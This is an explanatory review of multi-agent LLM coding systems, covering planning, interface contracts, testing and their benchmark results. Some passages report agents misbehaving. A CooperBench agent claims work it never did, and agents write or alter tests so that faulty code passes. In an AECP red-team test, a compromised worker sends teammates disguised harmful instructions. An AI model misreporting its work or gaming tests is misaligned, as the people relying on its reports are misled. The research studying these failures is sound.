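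### ProjectGen builds an architecture tree

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed ProjectGen separately from the VisionCoder group. Its plan is a tree with a fixed format. A module contains files, and a file contains classes, functions and any code outside them. Everything in the tree has a name and a description. Each file also has a path, and each function has a list of parameters with their names, types and purposes. Modules exist only in the plan, to group related files.

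ProjectGen works through three stages:

1. An architecture agent writes the tree.
2. A skeleton agent writes every file with its imports, classes and function signatures, but with the placeholder `pass` in place of each function's body.
3. A code agent fills in the bodies. It works through the files in dependency order, so that each file comes after the files it imports. In the licence-plate project, it would write the preprocessing file before the detection file.

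A judge agent checks the work at each stage. In the first stage, it scores the tree from 0 to 10 based on whether it covers the requirements, uses the names in the project's documents, has clear interfaces, and avoids circular dependencies. If two files import each other, no order puts each one after the file it needs. If the score is too low, the architecture agent revises the tree, but after three rounds the work moves on anyway. In the second stage, the judge compiles the skeleton and compares it with the tree. In the third, it suggests repairs after running a small set of "check tests", which are different from the tests used for the final score.

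ProjectGen starts with much more information than VisionCoder. Its input includes a requirements document, class diagrams, and an architecture document that lists the source files and summarises the classes and functions in each. For the larger of the two benchmarks, the researchers produced these documents from finished repositories. The architecture agent's job is therefore closer to converting an existing design into a format the other agents can use than to working out how to divide the project.

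The smaller benchmark is the Python part of DevBench, with ten projects that average 276 lines of code. The larger one, CodeProjectEval, has 18 projects that average about 2,400 lines. The table shows how many tests ProjectGen, MetaGPT and CodeS passed. CodeS sketches a project's folders, then its files, then its functions.

| Benchmark | Model | CodeS | MetaGPT | ProjectGen without judges | ProjectGen |
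|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevBench (124 tests) | DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 33 | 34 | 52 |
| DevBench (124 tests) | GPT-4o | 18 | 41 | 32 | 47 |
| CodeProjectEval (3,348 tests) | DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 35 | 38 | 160 |
| CodeProjectEval (3,348 tests) | GPT-4o | 5 | 28 | 25 | 310 |

ChatDev passed no tests on DevBench, largely because it always puts the program's starting point in a file called `main.py`, whatever the design requires.

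ProjectGen had the highest total in all four comparisons, but most of the improvement came from its rounds of checking and revision rather than its tree. With the tree but without the judges, it did about as well as MetaGPT or slightly worse. The rounds also gave ProjectGen feedback from the check tests, which the paper doesn't list among the inputs that the other systems received.

The largest result depends mostly on one project, a library called pyjwt, which accounts for 285 of the 310 tests that ProjectGen passed with GPT-4o. On the other 17 projects, ProjectGen passed 25 tests and MetaGPT passed 28. With DeepSeek-V3, ProjectGen passed none of the pyjwt tests. No system passed any tests on 13 of the 18 projects. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, so these totals are a poor guide to what current models can do.

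On the small projects, ProjectGen's errors were mostly inside functions, such as wrong results or badly handled variables. On the larger ones, most were import errors, which occur when one file imports something that another file doesn't define. An import error stops a test file before it checks any of the program's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also found that each round of feedback usually reported only the first error, so the agents could use up all their rounds fixing imports and never reach other mistakes.

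### A module plan that lists dependencies

In AECP, Xue and colleagues ask the leader agent to record these connections at the start. The leader's module plan has four main fields for each module: its path, its purpose, the modules it depends on, and its public symbols, which are the functions, classes and constants that other modules can use. For the licence-plate project, one entry might look like this (again an illustration):

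```
{
  "path": "plate_detection.py",
  "purpose": "Find the plate in the prepared image and cut it out",
  "depends_on": ["preprocessing.py"],
  "symbols": [
    {"name": "find_plate", "kind": "function"},
    {"name": "crop_plate", "kind": "function"}
  ]
}
```

VisionCoder's planners fix the inputs and outputs of every function before coding begins, whereas AECP's prompt tells the leader to record most symbols by name and kind only, without types, and not to guess how other code will call them. This is sensible if the leader doesn't yet know enough to guess well, because an early mistake would mislead any agent that relied on it. The workers settle the details later. The plan separately lists "seams", the data types that pass between modules, with the module that defines each type, the modules that use it and, if the leader is sure of them, the names of its fields.

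AECP also reverses VisionCoder's rule about the number of parts by setting a minimum number of modules in its prompt. The leader's plan for a library called dictdatabase has 26 modules. The leader can divide the program finely and still keep the team small because each worker owns a group of modules, and most of the experiments used three workers. VisionCoder gives every module its own Module Leader, so each extra module adds a planner.

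### The cost of splitting too finely

Small parts are easier to write, but they create more boundaries. In a project with m modules, each module can pair with m − 1 others. Multiplying m by m − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs that might have to agree is

m(m − 1)/2

Doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten modules make 45 pairs, and the 26 modules of dictdatabase make 325. The two modules in most pairs may be unrelated, but without a record of dependencies the agents can't tell which pairs they can ignore.

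Mistakes at module boundaries use up a good deal of a team's effort. Xue and colleagues examined a team whose agents sent each other ordinary messages while building the 104 NL2Repo libraries. The team used about 22% of its tokens redoing work because of incompatible decisions at these boundaries, and another 27% on repeated exploration, such as one agent investigating something that another had already worked out. These figures are estimates because a language model labelled the records.

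Finer splitting also repeats background information more often. In VisionCoder, every Coder receives a description of the project and the module along with its function signature. If this background takes 500 tokens, it adds up to 3,000 tokens in a project with six functions and 30,000 in one with sixty.

A dependency list reduces the number of pairs to check. In the licence-plate project, recognition depends on detection and detection depends on preprocessing, so only two of the three pairs are directly connected. Ten modules in a similar chain have nine connections, compared with 45 possible pairs. If each of m modules depends directly on at most d others, there are at most m × d connections, so for a fixed d the maximum grows in proportion to the number of modules. With 26 modules and a limit of three dependencies each, the maximum is 78 connections, compared with 325 pairs.

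The list also helps the leader assign the work. If three workers each take a consecutive stretch of the ten-module chain, only two of the nine connections are between modules written by different workers. AECP's leader uses the dependency graph in this way and can choose the number of workers to suit it. When Xue and colleagues let it choose, it assigned a single worker to 39 of the 104 NL2Repo tasks and more than three workers to only three.

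A language model writes the dependency list too, and if it leaves out a connection, the agents may never check that pair of modules. Some dependencies don't appear as imports. Suppose the preprocessing module shrinks the photograph to make detection faster. The detection module still finds the plate, but the characters are now too small for EasyOCR to read. The recognition module doesn't import anything from the preprocessing module, so a list of direct dependencies would not connect them.

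## Keeping separately planned modules compatible

VisionCoder's Module Leaders plan separately, so neighbouring modules may not fit together. Two leaders can make different choices about the data that passes between their modules, such as whether images are in colour or greyscale. They can also plan the same function twice. If both the preprocessing and the detection module blur the photograph, the second blur may remove the edges that detection needs. Zhao and colleagues designed MaCTG partly to fix these problems.

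For a planner j with the task T_j, planning alone looks like this:

P_j = F_ext(F_init(T_j), C_local)

As before, the planner drafts a plan and then extends it, but its context C_local contains only its own assignment and reasoning. Because it has no access to other planners' work, it can't detect a mismatch with a neighbouring module when it extends the plan.

### How MaCTG's planners share their plans

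MaCTG treats the team as a graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow runs from agent u to agent v if v uses information from u. Arrows can connect a leader to a subordinate or two agents at the same level. Each agent has a context C, which contains its task, intermediate results and anything other agents have shared with it. The general rule for updating the context of agent v is

C(v) = Φ(v, A({C(u) : u → v}))

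A combines the contexts of all the agents with an arrow to v, and Φ incorporates the result into v's existing context.

For the Module Leader that plans plate detection, the process has three steps:

1. It drafts a plan from its own assignment.
2. It receives the plans of the other Module Leaders and extends its draft with those in view. In slightly simplified notation, P⁽¹⁾ = F_ext(P⁽⁰⁾, C ∪ C_peers), where C_peers is the combined context of the other planners at its level.
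3. It submits the extended plan to the Team Leader for correction. The final plan is F_sup(P⁽¹⁾, C ∪ C_peers ∪ C_leader), where C_leader is guidance from the Team Leader's view of the whole project.

If the preprocessing plan specifies a greyscale image as its output, the detection planner can now write a function that accepts one. If both plans include a blur, one planner can drop it, either on its own or when the Team Leader says to.

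In practice, A is a dictionary that stores each planner's plan under its module's name and description, and Φ is a prompt template that tells the language model how to use those plans. The harness gives each agent the relevant text, but the model still has to notice any mismatch, and no ordinary software checks whether it has.

The order of the revisions also matters, but the formulas don't specify it. Suppose the preprocessing planner has chosen colour and the detection planner has chosen greyscale. If both revise at the same time, each may switch to match the other's old plan, so that they still disagree. The Team Leader would then have to catch the problem in the third step.

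The extra text does seem to help, since removing the second and third steps lowered MaCTG's pass@1 on BCVPP from 83.3% to 63.3%.

### A licence-plate project in two systems

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the process with a licence-plate project from the hard part of BCVPP. When ChatDev attempted the project with GPT-4o, its programmer agent wrote "let's assume the license plate is at a fixed position" and cropped the photograph at set coordinates. The program works only if the plate is at those coordinates. No other agent questioned the assumption before the programmer began coding.

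In MaCTG, the detection planner considered several methods, including Hough line detection, which looks for straight lines, and contour detection, which traces the outlines of shapes. It then read the plans for the other modules. The preprocessing module would supply a blurred greyscale image to make contours easier to find, and the recognition module needed an accurately cropped plate with legible text. Assuming a fixed plate position would have made no use of the preprocessed image and would have failed to give the recognition module the crop it needed. The detection planner chose contours, the Team Leader approved, and the finished program located plates with OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library.

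This trace is only one example, and it doesn't clearly show that the other plans kept MaCTG from making ChatDev's mistake. Both methods named in MaCTG's early planning are real ways to find a plate, so the other plans may only have helped the planner choose between two sensible options. The two systems also ran on different models, with DeepSeek-V3 doing MaCTG's planning.

### Coordinating by message

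MaCTG's planners exchange plans before any code exists. In a looser arrangement, agents would start work and message each other whenever they need to agree on something. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same starting code. Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works in a separate copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. When both have finished, the harness merges their changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them. For comparison, a single agent also implements both features.

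The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each set to prove that the features can coexist. The difficulty comes from overlap, since the two features' reference solutions conflict when merged directly in 77% of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Pair as a share of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
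| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks and single agents on nearly half. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30%, but the counts in the table add up to 46% fewer successes for pairs. In a small test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

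The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet forbidding messages did not significantly change the success rate. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about who edits which lines from agreement about what the code should do. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who edits which lines. In one case they divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the parameter values that their two pieces of code had to share.

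Changes can merge cleanly and still break the program. In an example from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent renames a field while another writes code that uses the old name. The two changes are in different places, so they merge without conflict, and each looks correct on its own. For this reason, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) also evaluates parallel work by running hidden tests after the merge.

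To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

- Expectation (42%): one agent explains what it is doing, and the other carries on as if that work didn't exist. In one run, an agent announced that it would call its partner's function, and the partner said where it would add the related code. The first agent then wrote its part without allowing for that addition.
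- Commitment (32%): an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see the other copy of the code and had to trust the report.
- Communication (26%): the agents never establish the information they need. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

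Expectation and commitment failures make up about three-quarters of the total, and in those cases the agents had already exchanged the relevant information. Fifty runs are too few for precise percentages, but they suggest that sending more messages wouldn't prevent most of the failures.

These results don't transfer directly to a team like MaCTG. CooperBench deliberately gives overlapping work to two agents of equal rank, whereas a competent Team Leader would try to give it to one agent. The models tested also date from 2025. The benchmark is better evidence about whether messages can replace a plan than about planned teams in general.

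### How much detail a specification needs

If messages are unreliable, a team can give each agent a more detailed specification at the start. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, measured how much this helps by splitting each of 51 Python classes between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy wrote about half of the functions without seeing the other half, and a script joined the results.

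The functions in a class share data, so both agents had to store it the same way. Chacón Sartori made disagreement likely by telling one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, which store values under labels. The specification came in four levels of detail. For comparison, a single agent with neither preference wrote the whole class.

| What the agents received | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
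|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

One of the classes stores students' marks. The agents had only names and inputs to work from, and the first stored students and scores in lists while the second used dictionaries. The combined class failed all 31 of its tests because list operations fail on dictionaries and vice versa.

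More detail helped the single agent and the pair about equally, so the gap between them stayed close to 30 percentage points at every level of detail. Part of that gap arose because the single agent could see the constructor, the function that creates the shared data, and the pair couldn't. When Chacón Sartori showed the constructor to all the agents in a second experiment, the average gap was 15.7 points.

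Chacón Sartori attributes the remaining gap to the difficulty of writing compatible code independently rather than to the conflicting preferences. The experiments can't establish this, because both agents in the pair kept their instructions to prefer lists or dictionaries even when they could see the constructor, and no pair worked without such instructions. Agents running on the same model without them might agree more often. Two functions in one class are also more tightly connected than two modules usually are.

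A third experiment examined repairs. The two agents wrote their halves from only names and inputs, and another agent tried to combine them into a working class. That agent received either the same sparse specification or the full one, with or without a report listing the conflicts between the two halves.

| Specification given to the merging agent | Without conflict report | With conflict report |
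|---|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The conflict report added nothing. An agent that learns that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary still needs the full specification to know which is right. However, an agent with the full specification could also ignore both halves and write the class from scratch. A single agent with that specification scored 88.3%, so the 88.9% result supports providing complete specifications but not dividing the work.

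### A contract that all the agents share

An interface contract records what one module offers to the others. In *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026), one agent turns the user's request into a single contract for the whole team, listing the requirements, files and function signatures. A second agent checks it for gaps. Each worker then receives the full contract and its own task but none of the other workers' code, so several can write at once.

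A reviewing agent compares each finished piece with the contract. A program called the Auditor also checks whether the signatures in the code match the recorded ones. If a worker has changed a signature without permission, the Auditor rejects the change, and the worker must restore the original or propose an amendment.

Contracts can be wrong too. In a game called Plane Battle, the worker that wrote the collision rules assumed that each player object had a width and a height, but the worker that wrote the player had followed the contract, which listed only a position and a health value. The reviewing agent traced the mismatch to the contract, added the two dimensions, and sent the player code back for correction.

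Lin and colleagues tested the system on five game projects, with ten runs of each. The hardest, a Roguelike (a dungeon-exploration game), needed 15 to 25 files. The score averages whether the program runs, responds to the user and follows the rules of the game.

| System | Plane Battle | Roguelike |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 50% | 10% |
| ChatDev | 90% | 10% |
| OpenHands | 90% | 30% |
| Contract-Coding | 100% | 47% |
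| Gemini Studio | 100% | 63% |

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, and Gemini Studio is a commercial product in which one model handles the project. The research systems ran on GPT-4o with a 16,000-token context limit, while Gemini Studio used the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a far larger context. The comparison with Gemini Studio therefore can't separate the effect of the contract from the effect of using a different model.

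Clearer support comes from an ablation in which removing the contract lowered the score on Plane Battle from 100% to 65%, largely because the agents forgot parts of the task. The contract for the Roguelike took about 1,900 tokens, compared with almost 8,900 for the program, so each worker could keep an overview of the project without reading all the code. Writing the Roguelike's parts in parallel took less than half as long as writing them one after another and gave the same score.

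However, the system combines the workers' changes to the contract only after every worker in a round has finished. A worker may therefore complete a module based on a contract that another worker has already asked to change.

### AECP has the harness enforce the agreements

AECP addresses late amendments and the broken promises observed in CooperBench. Its workers fill in structured records and can't send each other messages. The harness acts on those records according to fixed rules. Xue and colleagues want ordinary software to take over the parts of coordination that agents tend to neglect.

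Suppose one worker owns the detection module of the licence-plate program and another owns recognition, which needs the function `crop_plate`. The process would run as follows:

1. The detection worker declares `crop_plate` in a contract, with its inputs and the type of its result.
2. The harness creates a stub, a placeholder version of the module in the file where the finished code will go. The stub contains the declared function, but calling it produces an error because the function has no working body yet. The recognition worker can write the line that imports `crop_plate` immediately and won't need to change it later.
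3. The recognition worker registers that its code depends on `crop_plate`.
4. When the detection worker submits its module, the harness compares the code with the latest contract. If they contradict each other, it rejects the submission and names the problem. The worker must then repair the code or revise the contract.
5. If the detection worker revises the declaration of `crop_plate`, the harness marks the recognition worker as out of date. That worker can't finish its task until it has read the new contract and registered again.

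The comparison in the fourth step is a static check, which examines code without running it. The checker converts the source into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and looks for each declared function or class. It compares parameter names, order and stated types, and checks for missing attributes and unfilled stubs. Each comparison ends in a pass, a failure or an abstention, and only a provable contradiction causes a rejection. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, the checker rejected 16% of submissions.

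The fifth step guarantees only that the recognition worker reads the revised contract. The worker may still misunderstand it or leave its own code unchanged.

Some useful discoveries don't belong in a contract. For example, a worker might find that `getUserProfile` returns `None` when the user doesn't exist. In AECP, the worker records the finding with the code it concerns, and the harness shows it to other workers when they open that code. If the worker messaged the team instead, the others would have to remember the finding when they later worked on related code.

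A finding can come with a small test. The harness runs the test before sharing the finding and withholds the finding if the test proves it wrong, which happened in 14% of attempts. The harness limits each delivery to five findings of at most 280 characters, so even irrelevant findings take up little of the context window. On NL2Repo it made about 42 deliveries per task. According to a language model's review of the records, recipients used 36% of the findings.

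### Wasted work and AECP's results

Xue and colleagues chose these two kinds of record to reduce the waste they had measured in their message-based team, which used 26.8% of its tokens for repeated exploration and 22.2% for interface rework.

The figures come from Claude Opus 5, which read the full record of each run and labelled every turn. It counted exploration as repeated only if another agent had already found enough information to meet the same need, and it had to cite the earlier turn. A failed test alone didn't count as interface rework. The researchers checked 50 of the flagged events by hand and agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that the flagged waste was real, but the check didn't measure how much waste the model missed. The true shares could be higher, because the model left uncertain cases unflagged.

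The main experiment used five models and three whole-repository benchmarks. Across the 15 combinations, AECP's hidden-test pass rate averaged 0.521, compared with 0.471 for a single agent, but AECP used 46% more tokens. The gain varied, and a single agent still did best on easy tasks.

AECP scored 28.2% higher than a team with free-form messages, which puts the message team at about 0.41, well below the single agent. Both teams had the same leader, module plan and three workers, so the difference comes from how the workers coordinated. The message team's low score is consistent with CooperBench's finding that agents who coordinate by message can do worse than one agent alone. The AECP team also finished 16.5% faster than the message team.

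The extra tokens make the comparison with the single agent harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues point out that the single agent stopped on its own in 97% of runs, so a higher turn limit would have changed little. But the experiment didn't test other ways to use 46% more tokens, such as asking a second agent to review the finished program. The study also doesn't show how much of the gain in score comes from contracts and how much from shared findings, because it reports token use but no score for the version with findings alone.

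Removing messages had a security benefit. The researchers told one worker to send its teammates instructions for harmful changes, presented as compatibility requirements. In the team that used messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases, and a worker carried them out in eight. In AECP, none reached another worker because the compromised worker couldn't send messages. The test didn't cover harmful instructions hidden in contracts, findings or shared code.

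### Errors that a static check can't find

A static check can confirm that a function has the agreed signature, but not that it behaves correctly. If two workers interpret the four integers from `find_plate` differently, the code still matches the contract, but the program crops the wrong part of the photograph. The confusion between pence and pounds in the expense program would pass the check for the same reason.

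AECP's checker also abstains when it can't determine the answer from the source code, for instance when a function returns a value built by another function. It doesn't compare default values, so a function could have the agreed parameters and still behave differently when a caller leaves one out. It checks the module that provides a function, not the modules that call it, so a recognition worker that passes the wrong kind of image to a correct function gets no warning from this step.

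Chacón Sartori's conflict detector, which compares two agents' code in a similar way, had the same weakness. It flagged 63% of the cases in which the joined class failed at least half of its tests. The conflicts it missed included pairs of agents that both chose dictionaries but used different names for the entries.

Only a reader that understands the requirements can catch errors of meaning before the program runs, and *RTADev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the agents do this themselves. Its team works in phases and has a Product Manager, an Architect, a Project Manager, a Programmer and a Test Engineer. Whenever one of the first four produces a document or code, the agents from earlier phases compare it with their own work before any other agent can use it.

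Each reviewer follows a list of specific questions. When the Programmer finishes, the Product Manager checks whether the code implements every requirement, and the Architect checks whether the data structures and interfaces match the design. If all the reviewers approve, the work goes into a shared store that later agents rely on. Otherwise, the reviewers who objected read each other's comments, revise their own, and send the work back. The agent that produced it gets up to three rounds to correct it.

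Liu and colleagues give an example of the kind of mistake they want to prevent. A user asks for a program that can enlarge and shrink a sticker. The Project Manager's plan specifies only that a function should adjust the sticker to a suitable size, and the Programmer writes one that always makes it 300 by 300 pixels. The function has the planned name and would pass a check of names and types, but the user can't change the sticker's size. A reviewer that can see the original requirement might notice the problem.

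RTADev was tested on 120 websites, desktop applications and games, with GPT-4o mini as the model for every system. The score is the share of required features that worked when tested.

| System | Required features that worked | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 37.2% | 1,953 |
| MetaGPT | 34.7% | 44,122 |
| ChatDev | 41.0% | 39,319 |
| RTADev | 63.8% | 70,653 |

The reviews account for most of the improvement. On a subset of 60 tasks, RTADev scored 71.7% with all of the reviews and 40.8% with none. Skipping only the review of the Programmer's code lowered the score to 49.1%, so checking the plans was not enough. RTADev used about 36 times as many tokens as the underlying model did on its own. All of these systems ran on a small model from 2024 that made many mistakes for reviewers to find.

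Some mismatches between the documents and the code remained after the reviews. The reviewers are also language models and can overlook a vague phrase, as the Programmer did. If the plan never stated what the four integers in `find_plate` mean, the reviewers would also have trouble spotting a mismatch, because both readings would be consistent with every document. Running the program on a photograph would immediately expose the wrong crop.

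## Writing, testing and assembling the parts

VisionCoder starts running code long before the program is complete. It sends each function signature to a development group, a pair of agents called the Coder and the Tester. After they write and test the function, the planning agents that divided the project assemble the parts.

### One function in the development group

Zhao and colleagues describe the group's work as a loop:

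1. The Coder receives the signature, along with information about the project and the module, and writes a first draft.
2. The Tester receives the draft and the same information, and writes test code.
3. The Coder reviews the test code and corrects any problems it finds. Zhao and colleagues call this exchange pair programming, after the practice of two programmers working on the same code together.
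4. The harness runs the test in the project's Docker container.
5. If the test fails, the Coder writes a new version using the error message. This can happen up to three times.

Take `find_plate`, which receives a greyscale image and returns four integers that describe the plate's position. Suppose the plan asks for four zeros if there is no plate. The code below is an illustration, not VisionCoder's own output. The Coder's draft might be

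```
def find_plate(grey):
    _, binary = cv2.threshold(grey, 127, 255, cv2.THRESH_BINARY)
    outlines, _ = cv2.findContours(binary, cv2.RETR_EXTERNAL,
                                   cv2.CHAIN_APPROX_SIMPLE)
    return cv2.boundingRect(outlines[0])
```

This turns every pixel black or white, traces the outlines of the white shapes, and returns the left edge, top edge, width and height of the first one. The Tester might write

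```
def test_find_plate():
    photo = np.zeros((200, 400), dtype=np.uint8)
    assert find_plate(photo) == (0, 0, 0, 0)
    photo[120:150, 100:220] = 255
    assert find_plate(photo) == (100, 120, 220, 150)
```

The test starts with a black image, which has no plate, and then draws a white rectangle to stand for one. The Tester takes the four integers to mean left, top, right and bottom. When the Coder reviews the test, it changes the last line to `(100, 120, 120, 30)` to match its own use of width and height. This corrects the test if the plan's integers include width and height, but otherwise it makes a correct test fit a faulty function.

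The harness then runs the test, which crashes on the black image because there is no first outline to return. The Coder adds a check for this case, and the second version passes. It still finds plates poorly, because it returns whichever outline comes first, and a real photograph may also contain headlights and white paint. The test doesn't catch this because the test image has only one white shape.

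### From functions to a program

When all the functions in a module are ready, the Function Coordinator combines them into one script. The Module Leader then writes a test for the whole module, based on its original plan and the combined code. If the test fails, the Function Coordinator receives the error message and corrects the script.

A module test can find mistakes that function tests miss. Suppose another development group wrote `crop_plate` and read the four integers as left, top, right and bottom. Both functions pass their own tests. But when `crop_plate` receives `(100, 120, 120, 30)`, it tries to cut out the rows from 120 to 30 and returns an empty image. A module test that finds a plate and then crops it would fail.

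Finally, the Team Leader joins the modules. VisionCoder tests each module only once and doesn't test the finished project. Zhao and colleagues argue that the functions contain the complex code and have already had the most thorough checks, while joining modules is simpler and less likely to go wrong. Skipping the last test also saves tokens.

Problems at the assembly stage tend to come from mismatches between modules, and the code that joins them can easily contain one even though it is usually short. If the preprocessing module returns a colour image and `find_plate` needs a greyscale one, both modules can pass their tests and the program will still crash. The user has already supplied a photograph, so the harness could run the finished program on it once, which would use few tokens if the run succeeded. This would reveal a crash, but it wouldn't prove that the plate number was right.

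MaCTG gives the planners more to do during testing. In VisionCoder the Coder works directly from the error message, whereas in MaCTG the Function Coordinator guides the Tester, reads the traceback (the part of Python's error output that shows which line failed and why), diagnoses the fault and tells the Coder what to change. This should help when the cause lies outside the function, since the Function Coordinator knows the other signatures in the module. The Module Leader likewise suggests changes after a failed module test, and the Function Coordinator submits the revised module for approval. Without these checks, MaCTG's pass@1 on BCVPP fell from 83.3% to 57.8%.

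Zhao and colleagues call this process "multi-scale" validation, but the tests they describe cover only functions and modules. At project level, the Team Leader integrates the approved modules, but the description includes no test of the result. This makes little difference for a project with one module, because the module test covers the whole program, but in a project with several modules, the connections between them go untested until somebody runs the program.

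### How much testing can help

Small error rates compound across functions, as in the earlier example with twenty of them, but testing and repair can offset much of this. Suppose a program has n functions, each with an independent chance q of being faulty, and testing and repair remove a share r of the faults. The chance that every function is right is then

(1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

With twelve functions and a 5% chance of a fault in each, all twelve are right 0.95^12 of the time, or 54%. If testing and repair remove four fifths of the faults, each function has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the figure rises to 0.99^12, or 89%. The benefit is larger for longer programs:

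| Functions | All right without testing | All right with testing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real gains are likely to be smaller for several reasons.

Faults are correlated, because a model that misunderstands the request may make the same mistake in several functions. In the extreme case, all twelve functions are either right or wrong together, so the program is right 95% of the time without any testing. Removing four fifths of the faults would then raise this to 99%, a gain of four points instead of the 35 gained if faults were independent.

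Tests can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose tests miss half of the faults for this reason, while testing and repair still remove four fifths of the rest. Each function then has a 3% chance of being wrong, and all twelve are right 69% of the time.

Correct functions can still fail to work together. If the twelve functions form a chain, they have eleven connections. Even if each connection works 98% of the time, the chance that the whole program works falls from 89% to 71%.

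### Tests written without seeing the code

VisionCoder's Tester reads the draft before writing the test, so it can easily copy the draft's mistakes. In AgentCoder, an earlier system (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a programmer agent and a test designer agent receive the programming task separately, and the test designer never sees the code. Its prompt specifies tests of ordinary inputs, edge cases such as an empty list, and very large inputs. A script runs the tests and returns any errors to the programmer, for up to five rounds.

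Huang and colleagues tested whether the separation helps by having a single agent write the code and then the tests in the same conversation. They counted a test as accurate if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. Line coverage is the share of the reference solution's lines that the tests run. All these results use GPT-3.5.

| Measure | Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
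| Accurate tests | HumanEval | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Accurate tests | MBPP | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| Line coverage | HumanEval | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Line coverage | MBPP | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Correct programs (pass@1) | HumanEval | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Correct programs (pass@1) | MBPP | 79.4% | 89.9% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that doing both jobs may distract the agent, or that the code may bias the tests. For example, an agent that forgot about empty lists when writing the function may forget them again when writing the tests. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Also, neither benchmark requires more than one function.

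More rounds of repair raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 74.4% after one round to 76.2% after three and 79.9% after five. VisionCoder stops after three rewrites, so it may leave some faults that another attempt would fix.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) isolated how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They took 318 functions with real bugs from 17 Java projects, along with the corrected version of each. They asked 11 models from 2025 to write tests from one version or the other, then ran every test on both versions.

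One of the functions checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The buggy version wrongly returns "false" when the same text is stored in two different kinds of object. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring "false", so the buggy code would pass and the corrected code would fail.

On average, 3.84% of the tests written from buggy code treated the bug as correct behavior in this way, compared with 0.46% of those written from corrected code. The bug was caught by 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code and 8.51% of those written from corrected code. These percentages are all small because most tests use inputs that the bug doesn't affect.

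Better models may not solve this problem. The models that caught the most bugs when given correct code also tended to accept the most bugs when given faulty code. A model that understands code well can work out what a faulty function does and then treat that as the intended behaviour.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen also had the model describe what each buggy function was supposed to do, then write tests from the description alone. The share of tests that caught the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share that treated the buggy behavior as correct fell to 2.69%. When the model could see both the description and the code, the figures were 3.17% and 3.80%, almost the same as with the code alone.

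VisionCoder's Tester also sees both, but its information about the project and module comes from a plan written before the code, so that information can't reflect bugs in the code. The fix is easy for a module-based team because its planners have already written a signature and a description for each function. The harness could give the Tester those and withhold the draft. If the plan is vague, though, the Tester would still have to guess what the four integers mean and might reject a correct function.

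### How good agents' tests are now

Current agents write thorough tests for code that already works. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three coding agents to write new ones. The researchers then introduced up to 120 small changes into each project's code, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and measured the share that the tests detected, called the mutation score.

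| Author of the tests | Mutation score | Average number of tests | Tests that pass on emptied functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 81.8% | 299 | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 77.6% | 162 | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 47 | 8.1% |
| People | 62.5% | 263 | 10.7% |

The last column shows the share of tests that still passed after the researchers replaced the body of every function with a placeholder, which means those tests check almost nothing. The agents' lead also shrank as projects grew. Codex was well ahead of people on projects of up to 1,000 lines but about level with them on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines.

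These scores don't show how well the agents would test a new draft. The projects already worked, so an agent could run a function, record the answer and use it as the expected result. With a faulty draft, the same method would make the wrong answer the expected result. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found that 11.1% kept tests with unsound expectations. In some of these runs, the agent had identified the code's behaviour as wrong and still wrote a test that required it.

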